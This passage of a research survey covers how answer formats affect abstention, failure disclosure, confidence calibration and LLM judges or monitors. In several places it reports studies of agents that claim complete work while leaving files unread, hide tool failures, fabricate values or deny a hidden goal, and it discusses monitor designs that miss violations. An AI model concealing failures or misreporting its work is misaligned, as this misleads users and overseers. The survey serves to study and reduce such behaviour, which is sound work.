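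The third option also makes the problems harder. With two options, the conclusion must be either true or false, even if the model can't find a proof. With three, failing to find a proof is a reason to choose "Unknown", which in these datasets means that the facts don't settle the matter. In one FLD problem, GPT-5.4-nano had to decide whether "Kendra is presidential". With two options, it proved the conclusion from a chain of five facts. With three, it stopped after finding that no single fact stated the step it needed. The third option may therefore have made the model search less, rather than made it hide an answer it had already found.

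### How much of the abstention was warranted

When Ling and colleagues made the models choose between True and False on the problems they had declined, 66% of the answers were right. Guessing would give 50%. Let $k$ be the share of these problems that a model could really solve, and suppose it guessed on the rest:

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.66 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = 0.32$$

By this estimate, the models knew the answer to about a third of the problems they declined. Out of 100 problems, they declined about 34. They could solve 11 of these and would have had to guess on the other 23. About 12 of those guesses would have been right, so roughly half of the accuracy lost to the "Unknown" option would have come from lucky guesses.

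The 32% could be too high, although Ling and colleagues call it a strict lower bound. The follow-up message removed the option, but it also urged the model to pay more attention and assured it that the problem could be solved, so some of the right answers may have come from a better second attempt.

The share also varied widely. It was 67% for the model and dataset with the best forced answers, but only 5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where forced answers were right 52.5% of the time. That pairing also had the study's highest rate of "Unknown" answers, 69.4%, so almost all of the abstention there was warranted.

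Other results suggest that the models used the option with some judgment. They chose it more often on puzzles with more steps, although the rate could exceed 20% even for puzzles of one to three steps. On a separate set of problems that could not be answered from the facts given, they chose it 85.1% of the time, compared with 34.5% on the problems that had an answer.

The models were much worse at explaining why they had abstained. When asked whether a problem had been too difficult for them or was impossible to answer from the facts, they said it was impossible at least 94.6% of the time, although every problem had an answer. This need not be dishonest, since a model that has missed a proof may conclude that none exists. But a field for the reason behind an "Unknown" would do little to separate gaps in the evidence from limits of the model.

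### Evidence from the reasoning and the layers

Ling and colleagues argue that the models often reach the correct answer and then override it at the end. They used a small classifier to extract a conclusion from each model's written reasoning. Adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by almost 20 points, but the share of reasoning from which the classifier could not recover the correct answer rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%.

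This comparison covers all the problems, including those the models answered. On the problems they declined, the classifier found the correct answer in 40.6% of the reasoning and the opposite answer in 37.4%. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly even split doesn't establish that the text still contained the correct answer.

One of their examples shows how unreliable such readings can be. The facts imply that Jack is human and say that he is either a human or a phone, so he cannot be an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano wrote only that nothing forced Jack to be an iPhone, and chose "Uncertain". The researchers count this as reasoning that had reached "False". But the model had shown only that the claim was unproven, not that it was false, so its answer matched its incomplete reasoning.

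They also used a logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In OLMo 3 7B, which gives 33 such predictions, adding the "UNKNOWN" option raised that word's score mainly in the last eight layers. The increase was largest in the instruction-tuned version, smaller in the base model and close to zero in a version trained by reinforcement learning alone. This suggests that the habit comes partly from instruction tuning. It is weaker evidence that the model suppressed an answer, because the researchers didn't check whether the middle layers contained "true" or "false", and listing any new word as a permitted answer would probably raise its score.

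The problem may shrink in larger models. In the two smallest Gemma 4 models, the instruction-tuned versions abstained more than the base versions, but the difference nearly disappeared in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. Ling and colleagues warn that the commercial models they used ran on a partner company's servers and performed very differently from the public versions.

### When the right answer is missing from the list

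Adding "Unknown" as an option hardly affected results on four-option questions. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of any dataset. Relabeling the true/false options with letters changed little, so the labels A to D don't explain the small effect. But most of the four-option questions tested knowledge the models had, and the prompt added the option without otherwise mentioning uncertainty.

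A study with harder questions and newer models got different results. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 194 questions based on Arctic research, each with four answers and the option "I abstain from answering". When the right answer was on the list, abstention rates ranged from zero for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63.0% for OpenAI's Astra model. When the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, abstention rose by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

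Wilcox and colleagues classify every abstention as false if the right answer was available, which makes Astra look far too cautious. Their figures also imply that when the right answer was available and Astra chose an option, it was right about 92% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol answered nearly every question and was right about 58% of the time. Out of 100 questions, Astra would give about 34 right answers and three wrong ones, and Sol would give about 58 right and 42 wrong. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

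Even Astra chose a wrong option 26% of the time when no correct one remained. It may have gotten some of its correct answers by picking the most plausible option rather than knowing the answer. Some of the supposedly wrong options may be right, since models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

The wording of the option can matter too, unlike in the true/false tests. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan et al., 2026) removed the right answer from medical questions and gave 17 models one of three ways to avoid choosing a wrong one. On difficult clinical cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" more than 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. The options differ slightly in meaning, since "None of the above" was a correct statement about the list, while the other two admit that the model doesn't know or needs help. In Ling's prompt,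 the instruction had already defined the third option, so its name made less difference.

When the models could choose either "None of the above" or "I don't know", they chose "I don't know" in only 5% to 9% of cases on average, and a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. Offering "I don't know" had no consistent effect on mistakes. On the clinical cases, it raised GPT-5.2's share of wrong answers by three percentage points when the model answered directly and lowered it by six when the model reasoned first.

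### A section for unresolved items

An "Unknown" option covers one answer, but a model reporting on a longer task may have many things to disclose, such as a crashed test or a file it never opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

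A developer could respond by adding a section for open problems to the report's schema. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) tests this idea on a scenario from Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), who study reports that hide flaws in otherwise successful work. In that scenario, an agent's log contains a query that returned data and a broader query that never returned. The user then asks a question that only the broader query can answer. For example, the user might want a national result when the agent has data for only one region. The agent can report honestly that the national data has not arrived, or it can mislead the user by presenting the regional result as the answer.

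According to Rocchia, Huang and colleagues found that adding "Be honest in your response." substantially increased disclosure in most of their eight scenarios. In this scenario, GPT-5.5 never declined to answer because of the missing data, with or without the sentence. Without the sentence, 59% of the reports omitted the problem, but with it, 98% mentioned the problem as a caveat and still answered from the old data. GPT-5.5 recognized the missing data every time the researchers asked about it directly, so failure to notice the problem does not explain the omissions.

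Rocchia tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 artificial logs of this kind. The model wrote a prose answer and then a JSON record. The plain record had only a list of findings. The fuller record also had a section where the model had to list open items or declare that there were none. To check for false alarms, Rocchia also made a nearly identical version of each log in which the broader query did return.

| What the model wrote in the record | Plain record | Record with open-items section |
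|---|---|---|
| Reported the gap, query never returned | 5 of 100 | 29 of 100 |
| Reported a gap, clean twin | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Declared nothing open, query never returned | no such field | 71 of 100 |
| Declared nothing open, clean twin | no such field | 99 of 100 |

The fuller schema led to more disclosure and no false alarms, and a second run two days later gave nearly the same result (30 against 6). The open-items section may not be the only cause, because the fuller schema was also about nine times as long and had other fields for evidence and verification.

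Every gap reported in that section was real, but a declaration that nothing was open was much less reliable. If half of all logs had a missing result, 71 of every 170 such declarations, or 42%, would be false. When a result was missing, the model would only have left the problem out if there had been no such section, but with the section it usually made a false statement that passed schema validation. Rocchia recommends that software check these declarations against the log, for instance by looking for a query with no result, or mark them as unverified.

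### Whether the record added anything to the prose

In a second phase, Rocchia compared the effects of the records and the honesty instruction on the prose answer. A Claude model sorted the answers to the 100 logs with missing data:

| Request | Omitted the gap | Mentioned it but used old data | Withheld the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9 | 83 | 8 |
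| Plain record | 78 | 18 | 4 |
| Record with open-items section | 70 | 26 | 4 |

The last column is unreliable. Rocchia compared, as planned in advance, how often the model withheld its answer with the instruction and with the fuller record. The difference came from four logs, too few to be significant. Rocchia then checked a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, with the conditions hidden, and agreed with only 11 of the 15 that had placed an answer in the last column, below the 80% that the plan required. Rocchia also confirmed just one of the four logs behind the difference. The study therefore claims neither an effect on withheld answers nor the absence of one.

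The distinction between omitting the gap and mentioning it is more reliable, since Rocchia and the judge agreed on it in 46 of 48 answers. A five-word instruction reduced omissions from 73 to 9, while the long record schema with an open-items section left them almost unchanged at 70.

The record with the extra section included the gap in all 30 cases where the prose mentioned it, and in none of the 70 where the prose omitted it. The plain record included the gap in only 2 of the 18 cases where it appeared as a caveat in the prose. The extra section would therefore help a program that reads only the record, but a person who had read the answer would learn nothing new from it.

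The model may have kept the record consistent with the answer it had just written, as it would when it gives reasons after an answer. Rocchia lists other possible explanations, including that the schema could have shaped both the prose and the record, because the model saw it before writing the prose. The record might differ if the model wrote it in a separate call or before the answer.

Rocchia wrote the schema, for a code-review tool called *disensor*, and was also the only person to check the judges. To limit the effect of this conflict of interest, Rocchia published the plans and test cases before running the model. The finding that the section usually contained a false declaration is also unfavorable to the tool. The main limit is that the study tested only one model in one scenario.

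Selective disclosure can be harder to spot than a false declaration. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research report by the model GLM-5.2 whose limitations section listed five items but left out the two problems that invalidated the result. The report's main finding, a ranking, followed directly from numbers the model had chosen itself, and the report answered a different question from the one in the task.

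### Fields and instructions on the same failures

Required fields can work much better than they did in Rocchia's test. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example with a missing attachment or a crashed test. The models answered under three conditions: with no guidance, with an instruction to avoid unsupported claims and disclose the limitation, or with four required fields (STATUS, EVIDENCE, LIMITATION and NEXT ACTION). The table gives the percentage of responses that falsely claimed success.

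| Model | No guidance | Instruction | Four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| Average | 22.8 | 9.3 | 0.8 |

The instruction was enough for only some of the six models, while the fields worked for all of them. Responses also became more useful, because the models more often suggested a next step instead of inventing a result. However, the four-field prompt also used different wording and different rules for choosing a status, so the fields may not explain the whole improvement. Every tool failed, so the test can't reveal false alarms, as Rocchia's clean twins can.

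Two differences probably explain much of the contrast with Rocchia's results. Zhu and colleagues showed the model an explicit failure, whereas in Rocchia's logs the second result was missing and an older number was available to use instead. The four fields in Zhu and colleagues' format also made up the whole answer, starting with its status, while Rocchia's record came after the model had answered.

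The status line that Sethi and colleagues tested also came before the answer, but much of its success may come from its list of what counts as a failure. The line also helped predict whether the rest of the reply was honest. When the model wrote "FAILED", the rest was honest at least 99.7% of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated a value in 46% to 49% of replies.

Removing a required format sometimes helps as much as adding a field. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents questions about files that they couldn't open or that lacked the answer. Many of the tasks demanded a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When the researchers removed this requirement for three models with high rates of concealment, the share of replies that hid the failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from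 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. In a separate comparison, an instruction to avoid guessing and report problems lowered concealment by 33 to 48 points, but between a quarter and half of the replies still hid the failure.

### Training a model to disclose

An instruction or a field helps only in the prompts that include it. Training could make disclosure more dependable, but only if it rewards disclosure. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) train models to write "confessions". As Rocchia describes the method, the model first gives its main answer and then a self-report, which earns a reward for honesty independently of the answer. A model that took a shortcut can therefore admit it without lowering the reward for the answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that this training rarely left misbehavior unreported. It also notes that the training changes the same parameters the model uses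 for ordinary work, so it could in theory affect performance.

A confession and Rocchia's record both come after the answer. Unlike the record, the confession has its own reward, which may be why only the record repeated the omissions in the prose. Rocchia's test can't confirm this, because the record was also generated in the same output as the answer and the models were different.

Honesty learned on simple questions can carry over to harder ones. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples of confirming correct answers and admitting factual errors. The fine-tuned model usually told the truth when asked whether it had been working toward a hidden goal, despite instructions to keep the goal secret. The original model always denied it. A restrictive format helped here, since the model disclosed more when the questioning began with a multiple-choice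 question than with an open one.

Models trained with rewards only for correct answers can differ widely in how often they admit failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small Qwen model that already admitted some of its failures at an arithmetic puzzle. They trained it in 20 separate runs with the same procedure, which rewarded solving the puzzle and ignored whether the model admitted failure. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even a change in how the hardware grouped its calculations, which should make no mathematical difference, could move the admission rate from 19% to 85%.

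The format affected these models too. They had learned to put a paragraph break before an admission, and inserting that break made them admit failure more often. Adding a message that the answer was wrong had no further effect on how consistently they admitted failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues also made admissions more consistent by penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior on failed attempts, although in the small models this lowered the number of puzzles solved. The researchers did not test a separate reward for honesty, so it is unclear whether admissions would stay equally reliable from one training run to the next.

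## How far confidence scores from structured answers can be trusted

A program that can't check an answer may use a confidence score to decide whether to accept the answer or pass it to a person. A structured answer can come with at least three such scores. The model can write a number in a field, such as `"confidence": 85`. Software can also read the probability of the chosen label, either before or after masking.

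The last of these can be badly misleading. Suppose a model has to label a customer's mood, and the schema leaves out "unclear", the label the model prefers. The other three labels have a total probability of 0.10, so masking multiplies each of them by ten:

| Label | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| unclear | 90% | 0% |
| mixed | 6% | 60% |
| negative | 3% | 30% |
| positive | 1% | 10% |

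The program receives "mixed" with 60% confidence, although the model gave that label only 6% before masking. The 60% measures how strongly the model prefers "mixed" if it has to pick one of the three labels. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues implies that masking never lowers the score.

The same inflation can occur without constrained decoding, because researchers rescale token probabilities in the same way when they turn them into label probabilities. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a comparison of classifiers for political science, describes this rescaling.

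The score before masking is harder to misread but can be too low. Even when nearly all of a model's likely answers mean "mixed", that exact label may get only 6% because most of the probability is on "Mixed" or on openings such as "The customer seems". Many commercial services also don't provide this score.

### Two ways to judge a confidence score

Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

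$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers. It is 90% confident in five of them, and four are right. It is 60% confident in the other five, and two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 percentage points. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

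A score can have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that writes 70% beside every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its score doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. AUROC measures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The ten answers above have an AUROC of 0.71.

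### Label probabilities and written answers

Multiple-choice tests gave early evidence that label probabilities can differ from written answers. One scoring method that takes little compute is to compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of a reply and treat the most probable letter as the model's choice. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that this badly misrepresents what instruction-tuned models write. *Look at the Text* (2024) scored models on MMLU by both first token and written answer. Gemma 7B scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer, while a version of Mistral 7B scored about 53% either way.

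A later remedy, prefilling, has software write the opening words of the reply so that a label naturally follows. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) reports that this improved calibration on four benchmarks.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme version of the "unclear" problem. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, Qwen3 4B was about to answer the quoted question instead. It gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about five trillionths. Rescaling those five probabilities to sum to 1 still produced an ordinary-looking forecast.

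Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUROC to 0.62. Even then, a constant forecast of 50% would have had a slightly smaller squared error.

The rescaled score can still be useful when the permitted labels have a tiny total probability. Guo, Zhang and colleagues also examined a software library that prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is true or false. Together, the words "True" and "False" typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability. The library's score, the raw probability of "True", was no better than chance on MMLU and worse than chance on the trivia test TriviaQA. Rescaling "True" against "False" raised the AUROC to 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on TriviaQA.

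A low total is therefore a reason to test the score against known answers before using it. Guo, Zhang and colleagues treat a median total below one half as a warning sign and advise developers to check what the model writes without restrictions. They also warn that when two labels begin with the same token, that token can't distinguish them.

### High confidence on easy and hard tasks alike

Confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. The confidence scores came from token probabilities or from agreement among repeated answers, so the models did not state them. These are the averages for five of the datasets:

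| Task | Confidence | Error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields as JSON | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0.05 |
| MMLU, humanities | 73.7% | 33.3% | 0.14 |
| TriviaQA | 80.9% | 44.1% | 0.27 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 82.4% | 51.6% | 0.34 |
| Questions typed into Google | 80.6% | 80.4% | 0.61 |

Across the eight datasets, average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, and error from 3% to 80%. The models made almost twice as many mistakes on the Google questions as on TriviaQA, but were about as confident. The JSON task used templates, which may have made it unusually easy.

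Kotte then asks when a developer can guarantee that no more than a certain share of the accepted answers are wrong. If a model's error rate $\mu$ is above the target $\alpha$, the system must decline some questions, and there is a minimum that no choice of score can reduce:

$$\text{abstention} \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

On TriviaQA, about 441 of every 1,000 answers were wrong. To get the error rate down to 10%, a system with a perfect confidence score would have to withhold 379 of those wrong answers, which leaves 62 wrong ones among 621. The system must therefore decline at least 37.9% of TriviaQA questions and 78.2% of the Google questions. With real scores, it also withholds some right answers, so it has to decline more.

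The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble those used to set the threshold. When Kotte set a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, the accepted answers missed the 10% target in 14 of 16 runs. Every new dataset had an error rate of at least 40%.

These results compare different tasks. Kotte did not test the same questions with and without a required format, and left constrained decoding to future work. The study shows that structured answers can come with unjustified confidence, but not that the structure causes it.

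### The same questions with different formats

No published study appears to have compared confidence stated in prose, confidence in a JSON field and the probability of a forced label on the same questions. Researchers would need that comparison to find out whether the format matters. The evidence on calibration is therefore much weaker than the evidence on accuracy, where several teams have compared prose with JSON directly.

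Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, come closest to testing this. They had open-weight models classify texts, such as bank customers' messages by purpose, without writing out any reasoning. The table shows averages across nine models and five datasets.

| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage in a JSON field before the label | 71.9% | 0.217 | 0.618 |
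| Percentage in a JSON field after the label | 72.2% | 0.212 | 0.658 |
| Five-step verbal scale in a JSON field after the label | 72.3% | 0.150 | 0.636 |
| Label probability, masked plain text | 72.3% | 0.223 | 0.764 |
| Label probability, masked JSON | 71.3% | 0.222 | 0.760 |
| Agreement among ten plain-text answers | 72.4% | 0.254 | 0.569 |

The label probabilities in this table divide the total probability among the permitted labels, so they are scores of the third kind. They were almost equally well calibrated in JSON and plain text, which suggests that notation makes little difference when a model picks a label. They also separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated figures did. Replacing the labels with letters in masked JSON kept this advantage but cut accuracy to 68.3%.

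Cook and Song also compared two ways of rescaling the probabilities. One rescales once, after computing the probability of each complete label, and the other rescales at every token, as ordinary masking does. The choice changed the average ECE and AUROC by at most 0.002 in their experiments, although it reversed the result in the example with the answers AB and CD. However, they used only one prompt for each method and dataset, and they never had the model state its confidence in prose.

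A confidence field works slightly better after the answer than before it. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence stated after the answer was usually better calibrated, though the gains were modest overall and largest in mathematics. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that before answering, a model can only estimate its chance of solving the problem, whereas afterward it can judge the particular answer it gave.

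A format that leaves no room for reasoning may do more damage. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) gave a fine-tuned three-billion-parameter model the same kind of questions in two framings. With a natural prompt, its stated confidence was about 90% and its accuracy was 95.8%. When it had to answer in rigid tags, its stated confidence was 84.0% and its accuracy was 57.2%. Accuracy fell by almost 39 points but confidence by only about six, so the model went from slightly underconfident to very overconfident. Aggarwal attributes this to the lost reasoning, not to masking. The test covers a single small model that Aggarwal had trained to decline unpredictable questions, and larger models may react differently.

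If this pattern is general, any format that lowers accuracy will also worsen calibration unless the model's confidence falls too. That seems unlikely in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats such scores as invalid rather than just badly calibrated, because they don't rank right answers above wrong ones and no later correction can recover that ranking.

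### Why comparisons of the scores disagree

Studies disagree on whether stated confidence or token probability is better. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) favored stated confidence for chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but its results for Llama 2 were less consistent. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the result can depend on which prompt researchers use to measure token probability.

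Five models each wrote a guess and the probability that it was correct. With each guess and its stated confidence held fixed, the probability the model assigned to the guess was then computed after several different prompts. This probability averaged 15% after the bare question, with an AUROC of 0.57, and 73% after the prompt that had produced the guess, with an AUROC of 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so it distinguished correct guesses from incorrect ones better than the probability after the bare question, but worse than the probability after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. When the models chose a letter from a list, the AUROC changed by only 0.04 on average, and the prompt never changed which score was better, so closed-choice fields may be less sensitive to the prompt than free-text ones.

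This affects software that generates an answer in one call and scores it in another with a shorter prompt. A 50% threshold would reject most answers in one of Kim and Kang's contexts and accept most in the other. Kim and Kang advise measuring an answer's probability with the same prompt that produced it.

The calibration of stated confidence and answer probability can even change in opposite directions during a conversation. In an experiment in *Not One Belief* (2026), a user tried to persuade the model to change its answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, while that of its answer probability rose from 0.23 to 0.41. The drop in error for stated confidence wasn't a useful improvement, because stated confidence remained about 30 points below accuracy.

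### What makes confidence scores more useful

Repeated sampling is often better than a single stated figure. A developer asks the same question several times and uses the share of matching answers as the confidence score. In Kotte's tests, this method had the highest AUROC on seven of the eight datasets, including 0.82 on TriviaQA. On the eighth, JSON extraction, the margin between the two most likely tokens did better (0.82 against 0.73).

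*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) compared two ways of estimating confidence in Llama 3.3 70B's answers to questions about a table. The first was a confidence figure that the model wrote in a JSON field. It had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance, and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30. The second was the agreement among the model's answers when the researchers presented the same table as Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV. It had an AUROC of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.15.

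Sampling did poorly for Cook and Song, perhaps because they used a low randomness setting, at which the models tended to choose the same label every time. Sampling also can't make up for a schema that omits the right label. In the "unclear" example, about six of ten masked samples would be "mixed", which reproduces the misleading 60%. Avoiding this would require sampling with a schema that includes "unclear", or without a mask.

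Developers can detect this problem by reading the probabilities before masking. Software can record the total probability of the permitted labels, which is 0.10 in the example, alongside the chosen label, and send answers with a low total to a person. This takes little effort if the developer controls the decoding software, but no study cited here has tested how many mistakes it would catch in a deployed system.

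Developers can also correct the scores with labeled data. In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every option and whose maker promises good calibration. Jev judged whether passages were relevant to a search. Human assessors considered only 66% of the passages it scored above 0.9 to be relevant. Zhuang and colleagues then used 2,257 human judgments to fit a correction with two parameters, one that stretches or compresses the scores and one that shifts them all up or down. The correction removed much of the error and still worked on a new set of passages from a different year. However, it can't improve the order of the scores, and Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted in one prompt context did not carry over to another. Developers should therefore refit it when they change the schema or the prompt.

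Where token probabilities aren't available, changing the prompt can improve calibration. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models some principles about honesty and told them that a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost a point and "I don't know" earned 0.4. GPT-5 mini's ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.10 compared with a prompt that asked only for confidence. But the model did not get better at choosing which questions to answer. At the same share of questions answered, 35.5% of its answers were wrong with the new prompt and 32.3% with the confidence-only prompt.

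Some errors don't lower any of these scores because the model has no sign that anything is wrong. In a test on 55 invoice fields, *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.71 for token probabilities and 0.69 for stated confidence. Many of the mistakes came from unreadable scans or ambiguous layouts. For example, a model that accurately copies an account number already garbled in the scan can assign high confidence to every digit.

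## What this means for automated judges and monitors

Much of the software that acts on structured answers uses one model to check another. A judge grades answers, for example in a benchmark or when developers select training data. A monitor reads a model's transcripts and looks for harmful or unauthorized behavior. In a typical pipeline, the checking model receives instructions and a transcript and returns a small JSON object such as `{"harmful": false, "reason": "..."}`. Code parses the object, counts the verdict and acts on it, perhaps by blocking an action or sending the transcript to a person.

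The format can bias the result in several ways. In this example, the verdict comes before the reason, neither permitted value means "cannot tell", and a refusal in prose would not parse. Most of the direct evidence comes from judges that grade answers or check facts, so applying it to monitors is partly inference.

### Reasons before the verdict or after it

The results on math problems suggest that a judge should write its reasons first. Experiments on judges support this only in part.

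*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of replies with one reply in each pair labeled as better. In the main test, each judge scored both replies from 1 to 9, either directly or after a brief explanation. The final score was either the most probable score or the average of all nine scores, weighted by their probabilities. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the better reply got the higher score, with ties counted as half.

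| Judge | Most probable score, reasons first | Most probable score, no reasons | Weighted average, reasons first | Weighted average, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |

The weighted average helps because it breaks ties. Suppose a judge scores two replies, giving each a 7 with probability 0.6, and puts the remaining 0.4 on an 8 for the first reply and a 5 for the second. The most probable score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.2. Wang and colleagues think written reasons hurt because they commit the judge to one line of argument, and nearly all the probability then falls on a single score. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that weighted scores usually beat single ones.

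Giving reasons did help the smaller judges when they picked the better of two replies instead of scoring each one. Llama 3.1 8B's most probable choice was right 68.9% of the time with reasons and 58.9% without.

A judge can also write its reasons after the verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 3B and GPT-OSS-20B decide whether answers met the items on a grading checklist. Putting the verdict before the critique was the most accurate order in five of eight settings. The researchers suggest that when the critique comes first, a weak judge can write a mistaken one and then follow it. The labels they used to measure accuracy came from a vote of three stronger models, not from people.

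Giving the verdict first also made the judges more likely to decide that an answer met a requirement, so they correctly passed more answers that met it but also wrongly passed more that didn't. A monitor checking whether an agent had stayed within its permissions would miss more violations if its judgments shifted the same way.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares an automated judge's scores with human annotations. The two agreed better when the judge gave its score before its explanation. Leaving out the explanation cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10.

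By contrast, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent without explanations, although stronger models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed consistent or even improved on difficult comparisons. The test measured whether a judge's scores agreed with its direct comparisons, not whether they were right.

For newer models that use hidden reasoning, the amount of reasoning may matter little on simple checks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten such models mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect in JSON. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy and did about equally well with low and medium reasoning effort. But they could see the correct answer to each question, so they needed little reasoning. Most of the labels used to score the judges came from agreement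 of at least 90% among the judges themselves, which probably inflates their measured accuracy.

Reasoning matters more when the judge has to apply unfamiliar definitions. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, asked models to sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories with invented names such as "tomil". Adding a required reasoning field before the label raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points in all five model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 81.7% to 99.2%, even though it was already using hidden reasoning.

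These results suggest that giving reasons helps a judge most when the verdict depends on several steps, and can hurt when the judge is giving an overall impression of quality. Checking a long transcript to see whether an agent broke a written policy seems closer to Lin's task, but none of these experiments tested it.

### How much a verdict can express

Requiring JSON doesn't necessarily make a judge worse. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on other models' tool calls, Qwen3 32B did 4.8 to 6.5 points better with a structured JSON prompt than with a free-form one. A different judge, reviewing a different model, gained 3.9 points on easy cases and 2.4 on medium ones but lost 0.8 on hard ones. The JSON prompt also asked for a separate verdict on each measure, which may explain some of the gain.

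The range of permitted verdicts can matter more than the notation. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges used several formats to score 15,406 replies. When the judges could only accept or reject, two or more replies to the same prompt tied for the top score in 77% to 78% of cases. Ties fell to 60% to 66% on a scale from 1 to 5, and to 40% to 47% on a scale from 0 to 100. The 100-point scale was less precise than it looks because the judges mostly chose multiples of five.

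Ties matter when a monitor flags more transcripts than people can read. If it marks 200 transcripts as harmful and reviewers have time for 50, yes/no verdicts give them no way to choose which 50 to read. But finer scores may not improve the final decisions. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 models on selected replies and found no reliable difference between the scoring formats.

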